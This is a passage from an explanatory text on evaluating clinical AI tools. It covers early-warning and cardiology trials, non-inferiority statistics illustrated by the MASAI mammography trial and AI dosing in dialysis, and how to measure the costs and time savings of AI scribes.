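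Such a large trial was feasible partly because hospitals already record every in-hospital death and discharge date, so nobody had to telephone 60,000 people. The tool also had only one task, and its output could affect the outcome quickly and directly, because a deteriorating patient may die within days and hospital staff know what to do when they recognise the deterioration. An officer in Nairobi who corrects a prescription for a mild infection has much less influence on whether the patient is well two weeks later.

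A 36% reduction in the rate of death is still surprisingly large for a system that displays a coloured icon, and earlier research gives reason for caution. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, describes the evidence on mortality as mixed and finds that most of the favourable studies were not randomised. The trial also counted only deaths in hospital. Patients in the CONCERN group went home sooner, so they had less time in which a death would count. Deaths at home after 30 days would be a useful check. The system also depends on how nurses keep records, which Gleason says varies even within a unit, and she notes that busy nurses may enter measurements late. A hospital with different record-keeping habits might not get the same result.

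### Pooled results in cardiology

Combining several trials in a meta-analysis gives a more precise estimate if the trials tested similar tools and measured similar outcomes. Cardiology is a promising field for this because heart attacks, strokes and deaths are fairly common among its patients.

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 randomised trials with a total of 1,685,717 patients, but one British trial of AI stethoscopes accounts for 92% of them. That trial found no significant effect on the number of new heart failure diagnoses. Half of the trials that enrolled patients had 455 or fewer.

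AI-supported care significantly improved the primary outcome in 22 of the 31 trials (71%), but most of these outcomes were process measures, such as the time needed for a scan. Only three trials had a primary outcome that the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint. One was the Taiwanese ECG trial, one measured the return of an irregular heart rhythm after a procedure, and one counted new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths among stroke patients in China.

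For major cardiovascular events, Ong and colleagues pooled three trials of software that helps doctors interpret scans. These events occurred in 3.2% of patients with the software and 4.3% without it (risk ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96). They rate the certainty of this evidence as low and note that the result loses statistical significance if any one of the three trials is left out.

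That fragility arises partly because the reviewers, with so few trials, used a cautious method that produces very wide intervals when only two remain. The more important limitation is that the pooled figure largely reflects one trial. The Chinese stroke trial supplied 21,603 of the 23,218 patients and on its own found a hazard ratio of 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93). The other two trials tested a different kind of software, which helps doctors decide whether a patient with suspected or stable coronary disease needs an invasive examination. The definitions of a major event also varied, and some included procedures to reopen narrowed arteries. Because the coronary software can influence who has these procedures, counting them as events may reflect treatment decisions more than patients' health.

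A second review, the cardiovascular meta-analysis by Lin (2026), is more optimistic. It is separate from the audit of FDA summaries and covers 32 randomised trials up to January 2026. It reports that decision-support tools reduced deaths from any cause, with a pooled risk ratio of 0.84 (0.75 to 0.94), almost the same as the hazard ratio of 0.83 in the Taiwanese trial.

The review translates this into one death prevented for every 32 patients. That figure holds only if about 20% of patients would otherwise die. In the Taiwanese trial, where 4.3% of the control group died, doctors would have to use the tool for about 143 patients to prevent one death. A hospital should therefore estimate its own benefit by applying the risk ratio to its own death rate, and only if its tool and patients are similar to those in the trials.

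## Non-inferiority and equivalence trials: showing that patients do no worse

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. Nearly all the images are normal, and many countries are short of breast radiologists, so software that took over part of the reading would be worth having even if the programme found no more cancers than before. The claim for such a tool is that screening would be as good and take less work. A hospital might buy an AI scribe or a program that chooses drug doses for the same reason.

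The first results from MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in mammography, covered 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, these results served as evidence that detection had not declined. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography screening*, Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at the University of Cambridge, described one reader with AI as comparable to two expert readers or better, with considerable savings in staff.

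A superiority trial is a poor way to test such a claim. If patients do equally well with and without the tool, there is no difference to detect, and failing to detect one proves very little. Investigators need a design that can show patients do no worse with the tool.

### Hypotheses with a margin

The solution is to fix a margin in advance and test whether the data rule out a difference that large. Take an outcome that is bad for patients, such as a missed cancer. Let d be its rate with the new care minus its rate with the comparator, and let M be the margin. The hypotheses of a non-inferiority trial are:

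null hypothesis: d ≥ M (the new care is worse by at least the margin)

alternative hypothesis: d < M (the new care is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin)

An equivalence trial has a null hypothesis on each side:

null hypotheses: d ≥ M, and d ≤ −M

alternative hypothesis: −M < d < M

Investigators test the two null hypotheses separately and can claim equivalence only if they reject both. *Equivalence Tests* calls this procedure two one-sided tests. A non-inferiority trial needs only one of these tests, so it can reach the same power with fewer patients, as *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out.

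Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, compare this logic to a mirror because the null hypothesis is that there is an important difference, rather than that there is none. The margin is part of the test itself, so changing it can turn the same data from a success into a failure. In a superiority trial, the effect that investigators hope to detect only determines how many patients they need.

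Equivalence trials suit generic drugs, which should be neither too strong nor too weak. Most AI tools call for a non-inferiority trial, because it would not be a problem if patients did better.

### Reading the result from a confidence interval

A trial shows non-inferiority if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval is inside the margin, and equivalence if both ends are. Equivalence trials often report a 90% interval because it corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A 95% interval is stricter.

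Many trials express the margin as a ratio. A ratio below 1 favours the new care. If investigators accept up to 20% more bad outcomes, the upper margin is 1.20, and the matching lower margin for equivalence is 0.83 (1 ÷ 1.20). The four intervals below are invented.

| 95% confidence interval | Superiority | Non-inferiority (margin 1.20) | Equivalence (margins 0.83 and 1.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.92 | Shown | Shown | Not shown, because the new care may be much better |
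| 0.88 to 1.12 | Not shown | Shown | Shown |
| 0.80 to 1.35 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1.04 to 1.16 | Not shown; the new care is worse | Shown | Shown |

The third interval is inconclusive. The trial was too imprecise to rule out an important difference, but it did not show that the new care is worse.

In the fourth case, as Schumi and Wittes explain, the new care is both inferior and non-inferior. It gives worse results, but the investigators decided beforehand that a difference this small would not matter. Only a very large trial is likely to produce such an interval.

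Investigators who have shown non-inferiority can then test for superiority with the same confidence interval, without correcting for multiple tests. They can also test for superiority first and then for non-inferiority, but only if they fixed the margin before the trial. In the Kenyan trial, the interval for treatment failure had an upper limit of 1.08, but the investigators could not have claimed non-inferiority by choosing a margin of 1.20 afterwards.

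### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A small trial can find no significant difference even when a tool makes patients do worse. Suppose treatment fails in 10 of 200 patients with a new tool and in 10 of 200 without it. The estimated difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.3 percentage points fewer failures to 4.3 points more. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that nearly doubles the failure rate, from 5% to 9.3%. With 5,000 patients in each group and the same rates, the interval would extend only 0.9 points either way.

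Researchers have often mistaken a non-significant result from a superiority test for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them (67%), the researchers made this mistake, and only 23% of the reports used an appropriate test with a margin fixed in advance.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI took place at four sites in south-west Sweden, within the national screening programme. The investigators randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and analysed all but 19. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported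 the primary outcome.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or higher. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests, and they often overruled the software. They were told to recall women with roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

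The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, with a margin of 20%. Interval cancers here included any that appeared within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Readers missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew quickly afterwards. Women experience interval cancers, so their rate is closer to a patient-centred outcome than a count of cancers found at screening, but it is still a surrogate for death from breast cancer.

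| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 is just below the margin of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With 84 in the AI group, the upper limit would have been about 1.21 and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority.

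In absolute terms, the margin allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women screened (20% of 1.76), or one for every 2,800. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an estimated difference of 0.21 fewer per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The trial was also somewhat lucky to pass. If both ways of reading had resulted in 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of getting its upper limit below 1.20. An 80% chance would have required more than 200,000 women in each group. The investigators calculated that they needed 100,000 women in total, so they presumably assumed that interval cancers would be more common or that the software would reduce them.

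The result for workload is much more precise. Radiologists in the AI group made 48,444 fewer readings, a cut of 44%, or about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. They did not hold more meetings to discuss difficult cases, which took place for just under 4% of women in both groups. Hernström and colleagues counted readings rather than hours, so the reduction in working time would be 44% only if a reading took equally long in both groups.

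### The reported 12% reduction

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, announced in *MASAI RCT* a 12% reduction in interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also presents the reduction as something the trial achieved, and quotes the head of a breast imaging unit calling it clinically relevant.

The trial did not establish that interval cancers fell. The best single estimate is a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Gommers and colleagues wrote that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). By the formula for superiority trials, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have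 an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

ScreenPoint Medical also advertised 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers. This figure compares 43 cancers in the AI group with 59 in the control group, a ratio of 0.73 with a confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 1.08. Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

The difference in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031), but it does not show that women were better off. The calculation treats interval cancers as the ones that screening missed:

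with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found at screening. These cancers raise the sensitivity even if some of them would never have caused illness.

The types of cancer found are partly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and the low-grade in situ form that most suggests overdiagnosis was no more common with AI (three cases in each group). But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 without AI to 100 with it, and the number of cancers at stage 2 or above was almost the same (73 with AI, 76 without). If the software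 finds dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds, but MASAI covered only one round.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, calls the 12% reduction in interval cancers non-significant but says the MASAI results confirm the role of AI in the future of mammography. That conclusion is reasonable if the role is to save radiologists' work, but it goes too far if the role is to prevent interval cancers.

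### Choosing the margin

A margin is partly a value judgement. At MASAI's margin, a programme would save about 2,600 readings for each extra interval cancer. A country with too few radiologists to screen everyone on time might accept that trade-off, while a country with plenty might not. Schumi and Wittes suggest asking clinicians and patients what they would give up, but warn that regulators may want a firmer justification.

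Medicines regulators base the non-inferiority margin on the comparator's effect. Hardly any non-inferiority trials have an untreated group, so a new treatment could pass and still be no better than nothing. To prevent this, statisticians use earlier trials to estimate the comparator's advantage over placebo and take the cautious end of the confidence interval, which Schumi and Wittes call M₁. They then choose a smaller amount, M₂, as the largest clinically acceptable loss. A common rule sets the margin at no more than half of M₁. In an example from *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025), the comparator is better than placebo by at least 5 points on some scale, so the margin should be no more than 2.5 points.

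For mammography, the counterpart of a placebo is one radiologist reading without software, rather than no screening, because a programme could save work simply by dropping the second radiologist. The relevant M₁ is therefore what the second radiologist contributes. If dropping the second radiologist raised interval cancers by 15%, a margin of 20% would allow that entire contribution to be lost. MASAI had no group in which one radiologist read alone, so it did not measure this contribution directly. The 29% rise in detection suggests that the software contributed something, since a single unaided radiologist would be very unlikely to find more cancers than two.

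Axelsson adds that if researchers in a field treat an effect of a certain size as important when it favours a new treatment, they should not treat the same effect as trivial when it goes the other way. By this standard, a 20% margin is hard to defend to anyone who considers a 12% reduction in interval cancers important.

A wider margin allows a smaller trial. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, just as halving the effect to be detected does in a superiority trial. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment Effects*, a study of registered and published trials, notes that investigators may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of a huge trial.

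*The tyranny of non-inferiority trials* argues that the standard is already too demanding, because the perceived need to prove non-inferiority has limited the opportunities to replace approved treatments with lower doses or shorter courses, which would be cheaper and less toxic. The argument has some force for AI as well. If even a trial with 106,000 women passes only narrowly, few makers of labour-saving software will ever be able to prove non-inferiority on a rare outcome. But a wider margin would make the trial easier to pass without making the software safer, so a buyer should look at the confidence interval itself and decide whether its unfavourable end is tolerable.

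### How a trial can pass for the wrong reasons

Careless work usually makes it harder to show superiority, but it can make non-inferiority easier to show. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial in which the randomisation fails so badly that half of the patients in each group receive each treatment. The groups would have similar results, and the new treatment would probably be judged non-inferior even if it were worse.

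Trials of AI are vulnerable to a milder form of this problem because clinicians can ignore the software. Suppose a tool would cause 30% more missed diagnoses if clinicians always followed it, but in the trial they follow it half the time. The increase would then be about 15%, which is within a 20% margin. It would be larger at a hospital whose staff trusted the tool more.

Investigators can respond by running two analyses. An intention-to-treat analysis includes all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those whose care followed the protocol. The per-protocol analysis removes the diluting effect but loses the protection of randomisation, because patients whose clinicians follow the protocol may differ from the rest. Schumi and Wittes prefer to run the trial carefully and rely on the intention-to-treat analysis. When they wrote,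 European regulators required a drug to pass both analyses.

Poor adherence does not explain MASAI's result. The software analysed the mammograms of more than 99% of the women in the AI group, and only 30 women in the control group had an AI-supported reading. The large difference in detection also shows that the two groups received different care.

A treatment or AI system can also pass a non-inferiority trial because the comparator is weak, such as an old drug given at too low a dose, or clinicians who are inexperienced or overworked. MASAI's comparator was strong, since two radiologists read each mammogram and 11 of the 16 who took part read more than 5,000 a year. Axelsson advises against the design when no comparator is well supported by evidence, because being no worse than an unproven treatment is little evidence of benefit.

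Small losses can also add up over a series of trials. If product B is non-inferior to A, and C is non-inferior to B, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin. Suppose three products replace double reading in succession, and each allows 10% more interval cancers than its predecessor. Each is within a 20% margin of its predecessor, but the third allows 33% more interval cancers than double reading. Statisticians call this biocreep for drugs and technocreep for devices. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials of the comparator against placebo. For mammography software, this would mean comparing new products with double reading, or at least with the interval cancer rate under double reading, and not only with the previous software.

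Technocreep is a particular concern for AI because companies update their products often. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. If a company showed only that each later version was about as good as the previous one, small losses could add up until the product performed much worse than the version in the trial.

### AI dosing for anaemia in dialysis

People on dialysis often have anaemia because failing kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Doctors replace it with drugs and adjust the dose to keep haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, between 10 and 12 grams per decilitre (g/dL). Too high a dose can push haemoglobin to normal levels, which in these patients raises the risk of blood clots. The adjustments are repetitive, so software that did them as well as a doctor would save time.

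*Computer-assisted prescription of erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis* (Lim, Lin and colleagues; NCT04185519) reports a trial of four models at a hospital in Taiwan. The researchers randomised 124 patients to receive doses chosen by doctors or by AI. Over six months, the AI group received three rounds of dosing from each model in turn. A second doctor, who did not know whether a colleague or a model had chosen a dose, replaced any that looked dangerous. This happened 11 times in the AI group and 5 times in the doctor group.

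The primary outcome was the average distance between a patient's haemoglobin and 11 g/dL, with a margin of 0.25 g/dL. The secondary outcome was the share of patients between 10 and 12 g/dL, with a margin of 15 percentage points. The simplest model, a set of decision trees called REEM trees, met both margins, and the other models met neither.

The second model in the sequence, a type of random forest, failed the non-inferiority test even though neither the average haemoglobin nor the share of patients in the target range differed significantly between the groups in any of its three rounds. The confidence intervals were too wide, or too far to the wrong side, to rule out a difference as large as the margin. These results do not establish that the model dosed as well as the doctors or that it dosed worse.

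All four models had passed the same earlier test by predicting haemoglobin in stored records with an average error below 0.5 g/dL, but this metric did not identify the model that would pass in patients. Lim and colleagues think one reason is that average error gives equal weight to errors inside and outside the target range. The models also chose either no drug or the maximum dose more often than doctors did.

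The evidence for the successful model is weaker than "non-inferior to physicians" suggests, because the margins were generous. Doctors usually kept haemoglobin within about 0.75 g/dL of the target, but a model could average almost 1 g/dL from the target and still pass, which would put a typical patient near the edge of the range. The secondary margin would have allowed the share of patients in range to fall from about 75% to 60%.

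The order of the tests may also have helped. These drugs take time to change haemoglobin, a delay that Lim and colleagues list among the trial's limitations. REEM trees were tested first, when patients' haemoglobin still partly reflected the doses doctors had prescribed before the trial, which would have made the two groups look alike. When patients dropped out, the investigators filled the gaps with their last recorded values, a method that Axelsson warns can bias a trial towards non-inferiority if used inappropriately. A longer trial of REEM trees alone, with a narrower margin, would be a fairer test.

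### Screening with one reader

MASAI's result does not transfer directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. American hospitals have no routine second reading to remove, so they cannot expect the 44% reduction in reading workload. They need to know whether the software helps a single radiologist find more clinically important cancers without recalling many more healthy women, which is mainly a question of superiority.

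MASAI offers some indirect support, because if one radiologist with AI does about as well as two without it, AI should also help a radiologist who works alone. But most of the mammograms at the hospitals in the main US trial are three-dimensional, whereas MASAI used two-dimensional images. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards, and it is uncertain how the software would affect radiologists who recall more readily.

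*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and cancer detection was non-inferior (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI-STREAM is more relevant to the United States because it took place in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as in the United States. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. The review includes a pooled ratio for the three studies but advises against using it because the studies had different research questions. It gives no interval cancer figures for ScreenTrustCAD or AI-STREAM.

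UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* announced the US trial, PRISM, which is funded by the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. It uses Transpara, the same software as MASAI. According to UC San Diego's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, the investigators aim to include 400,000 screening examinations at six regional health systems. A computer randomises each examination within minutes of the scan, and radiologists don't know whether AI is available until they open the images. If a woman returns the following year, the computer randomises her new examination too, so PRISM will be better at measuring the effect of a single AI-supported reading than that of several years of AI-supported screening.

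The primary outcomes are cancer detection and recalls, and interval cancers are a secondary outcome. An earlier registration, which MedPath's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Breast Cancer Screening* reproduces, planned for 154,474 participants and included something close to a non-inferiority margin. The investigators asked whether, once radiologists had got used to the software, it would raise the recall rate by no more than 1.5 percentage points, or 15 recalls per 1,000 women. For comparison, with AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI and 0.7 more in AI-STREAM.

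The history of computer-aided detection gives American radiologists a reason to want such a trial before they adopt the software widely. UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this older technology, which also marked suspicious areas on mammograms. It had FDA clearance and insurance coverage, and by 2016 more than 90% of US imaging centres used it. Some large studies then found that it increased recalls and made radiologists less accurate.

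Transpara also has FDA clearance, but the FDA can find a program "substantially equivalent" to an older one even if no one has counted interval cancers or set a non-inferiority margin for them. A cleared program may therefore be better or worse for patients than a radiologist working alone.

PRISM began in October 2025. BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* lists March 2028 as the expected completion date for the primary outcomes and March 2030 for the whole study. PRISM has nearly four times as many examinations as MASAI, so its confidence interval for interval cancers would be about half as wide if these cancers were equally common in both trials. They will probably be less common in PRISM, because the earlier registration counted missed cancers over one year and MASAI followed women for two.

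## Measuring resource use: staff time, tests, bed days and billing

Radiologists in MASAI made 44% fewer readings with AI, but a screening programme cannot work out how much money it would save from that figure alone. The programme has to pay for the software, and it spends less on staff only if it employs fewer radiologists or avoids hiring more. The same problem arises with any tool meant to improve efficiency. AI scribes are a good test case because hospitals buy them largely to save clinicians' time, and the record system logs much of that time automatically.

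### What to count

An evaluation of resource use should cover everything the tool might change, including costs in other departments and after the patient goes home.

| Item | Where the data come from | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and running costs | Contracts, invoices and fees per use | Fees that rise as staff use the tool more |
| Integration, training and monitoring | Project accounts and staff hours | Work by the hospital's own IT staff |
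| Staff time | System logs and time studies | Work that moves to someone else |
| Extra tests and referrals | Orders and billing records | Tests that follow a false alarm |
| Bed days | Admission and discharge records | Readmissions |
| Later care | Linked records and insurance claims | Costs after the study ends |

The model may be one of the smaller costs of using clinical AI. A hospital also needs people to connect the software to its records, train users and check that performance has not drifted. The cost of this work is easy to overlook because employees already on the payroll do much of it, but it takes time from their other duties.

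Later care can cost more than the tool. In the colonoscopy simulation, detection software led to follow-up for 635 more people per 10,000 over ten years. A hospital that counted costs only through the day of the first examination would miss the cost of that follow-up.

Bed days are easy to misread. A patient who dies on the second day uses fewer bed days than one who recovers after a week, so a harmful tool could shorten the average stay. Bed days also differ in cost. In the CONCERN trial, patients went home sooner, but more of them had an unplanned transfer to intensive care, where a day costs far more than on a ward. An empty bed saves little money unless another patient needs it or the hospital can run the ward with fewer staff.

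### How researchers measure time and cost

Most studies of scribes use system logs. Epic's record software tracks how long each clinician actively works in it, and researchers divide that time by scheduled clinic hours to compare a full-time doctor with one who sees patients one day a week.

Studies define after-hours work differently. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, counts the working day from 30 minutes before the first appointment to 30 minutes after the last. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, counted all time outside scheduled hours as work outside work. A note that a doctor finishes 20 minutes after the last patient leaves would be ordinary work under the first definition and after-hours work under the second.

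Logs also omit phone calls, conversations in corridors and anything else that happens away from the screen. An observer with a stopwatch can record these, but time studies are expensive, and people may work differently when someone is watching.

Clinicians' own estimates of how much time they have saved are much easier to collect, but they are a poor guide. In the UCSF study, 86.5% of the 252 physicians who completed a survey said that the scribe reduced their documentation time, but the size of the reduction they reported had no significant association with the change in the logs. The researchers suggest that physicians are relieved of having to remember the whole conversation, which can feel like saved time. A hospital may value this relief but cannot budget for it as hours saved.

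Researchers usually use billing data to measure tests, treatments and admissions. These data show what a hospital charged, which may differ from what it spent and from what its staff did. To estimate cost, analysts can count each resource used, such as nurse hours, scans and bed days, and multiply each count by the unit cost.

### Why analysts compare mean costs

Health care costs are skewed, with most patients costing little and a few costing a great deal. In an invented example with 100 patients in each group, ordinary care costs $100 per patient, and a serious complication brings a patient's total to $5,000. The tool adds $20 per patient and reduces complications from 10 to 7.

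| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a complication | 90 at $100 | 93 at $120 |
| Patients with a complication | 10 at $5,000 | 7 at $5,020 |
| Median cost | $100 | $120 |
| Mean cost | $590 | $463 |
| Total cost | $59,000 | $46,300 |

The median cost per patient is $20 higher with the tool, but the mean is $127 lower. The mean is the right basis for a budget because only the mean, multiplied by the number of patients, gives the total bill.

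Skewed data also make the mean difference imprecise. In this example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about $505 less per patient to $251 more, because the result depends on only 17 expensive patients. Analysts often calculate this kind of interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the trial's patients and measuring how much the difference varies. They should not drop the expensive patients to get a tidier result, because someone still has to pay for those patients' care.

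*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which scribes modestly reduced the median time spent on documentation. A hospital cannot multiply this change in the median by its number of visits to find the total hours saved. The notes also got longer, so colleagues may have spent more time reading them, which would offset some of the saving.

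### What scribes do to clinicians' time

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomised 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or usual care for two months. The primary outcome was the logged time physicians spent writing notes. Compared with the control group, that time fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX (95% confidence interval from a 9.4% decrease to a 5.9% increase).

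DAX's interval includes a saving almost as large as Nabla's, so these results do not show that Nabla is better. Showing that would require a direct comparison of the two products.

Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, and those visits would otherwise have taken as long to write up as the rest, it cut writing time in them by about a third. Using it in every visit might not triple the benefit, because physicians may already have picked the visits where it helped most.

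A second trial used a form of stepped-wedge design, randomising when 66 practitioners in two US states began using a scribe. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* says the trial appeared in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, but its reference is to *NEJM AI*, a separate journal that also published the three-group trial. The main outcomes concerned well-being, and work exhaustion fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Time on notes, a secondary outcome, fell by 0.36 hours a day (0.17 to 0.55), or about 22 minutes.

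Practitioners in this trial also spent half an hour less each day on work outside working hours, but this result lost statistical significance when the investigators removed the highest 3% of daily values. Those values belong in a count of total hours if they were real late evenings, but not if they were recording errors. In either case, a hospital should not rely on a saving whose statistical significance depends on so few daily values.

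The largest study, which Rotenstein's team published in JAMA in April 2026, was not randomised. It examined whether time use changed more among 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe than among 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems between 2023 and 2025.

| Measure | Change with a scribe (95% confidence interval) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the record, per 8 scheduled hours | 13.4 minutes less (9.1 to 17.7) | 3.0% less |
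| Documentation time, per 8 scheduled hours | 16.0 minutes less (13.7 to 18.3) | 10.0% less |
| Work outside scheduled hours, per 8 scheduled hours | 3.1 minutes less (6.8 less to 0.5 more) | Not significant |
| Visits per week | 0.49 more (0.17 to 0.81) | 1.7% more |

(Elsewhere the article gives the relative reductions in time as 3.3% and 11.7%. The lower figures match the adopters' times before they had a scribe.)

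Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt the scribe, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. The estimated saving in documentation time is still close to the 9.5% found for Nabla in the randomised trial, so a saving of about a tenth is believable. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation, but only about a third of adopters used it that often.

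### When saved minutes become a saving

Documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes but total time in the record fell by only 13.4, so clinicians apparently used a little of the time saved for other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest they may have been checking notes, answering patients' messages or reviewing test results. This work may be useful, but the study did not measure how they used this time.

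Thirteen minutes is also hard to use. In a clinic with 16 half-hour appointments, it comes to less than a minute per patient, and no one can fit another appointment into that. None of the five systems required adopters to see more patients, and on average adopters saw one more every two weeks. Among the three specialty groups, the one that saved the most time was not the one that added the most visits:

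| Specialty | Fewer minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled hours | Extra visits per week |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 26.9 (22.1 to 31.7) | 0.18 (−0.47 to 0.83) |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 (9.9 to 15.1) | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 (1.2 to 12.8) | 0.37 (−0.28 to 1.01) |

Primary care clinicians saved more than twice as much documentation time as medical specialists, but the data do not establish that they saw any more patients. When clinicians were grouped by role, time savings did accompany additional visits. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants with a scribe saved 27.6 minutes and added 1.94 visits a week. Residents (doctors in training) saved 94.4 minutes and added 2.56 visits, though only 37 of them adopted a scribe.

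Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors who each work 200 clinic days a year. Saving each doctor 13.4 minutes a day frees about 4,500 hours a year, worth $670,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If the doctors are on fixed salaries and see the same patients, the hospital still spends the same amount on them. It saves cash only if it pays for fewer hours, for example by cutting overtime or ending a contract for human scribes. About 15% of UCSF's outpatient physicians used human scribes before the AI version arrived. The hospital can also earn more if doctors fill the time with extra visits.

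Less exhausted doctors may be less likely to resign, and replacing a doctor is expensive, but a hospital would need to count resignations to claim that benefit. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout that earlier studies found.

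Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that each adopter brought in an extra $167 a month from visits at Medicare rates ($87 to $248), or about $2,000 a year. There is little public information on prices. In a co-written blog post on scribe economics, Renard (2026) puts the cost at $1,200 to $3,600 per physician a year. At those prices, a hospital could end the year anywhere from $800 ahead to $1,600 behind for each adopter, before paying for training or for the rooms and nurses that extra visits need. The JAMA researchers say they cannot determine from their data how the costs and benefits balance, because purchase and implementation costs vary.

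### Revenue for the hospital, cost for the insurer

Extra revenue benefits only the hospital. US payers assign each medical service a number of relative value units (RVUs), which reflect the work and expense involved, and pay a set amount per unit. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at UCSF. Physicians who adopted an AI scribe billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75). At Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32 per unit, that is $3,044 a year per physician. Insurers did not reject a larger share of the claims.

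An insurer, employer, patient or taxpayer pays the hospital that $3,044, and what it covers depends on why the bill went up.

| What changes | Hospital paid per visit | Insurer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor sees one more patient | Earns more | Pays more | Uses more staff time and provides more care |
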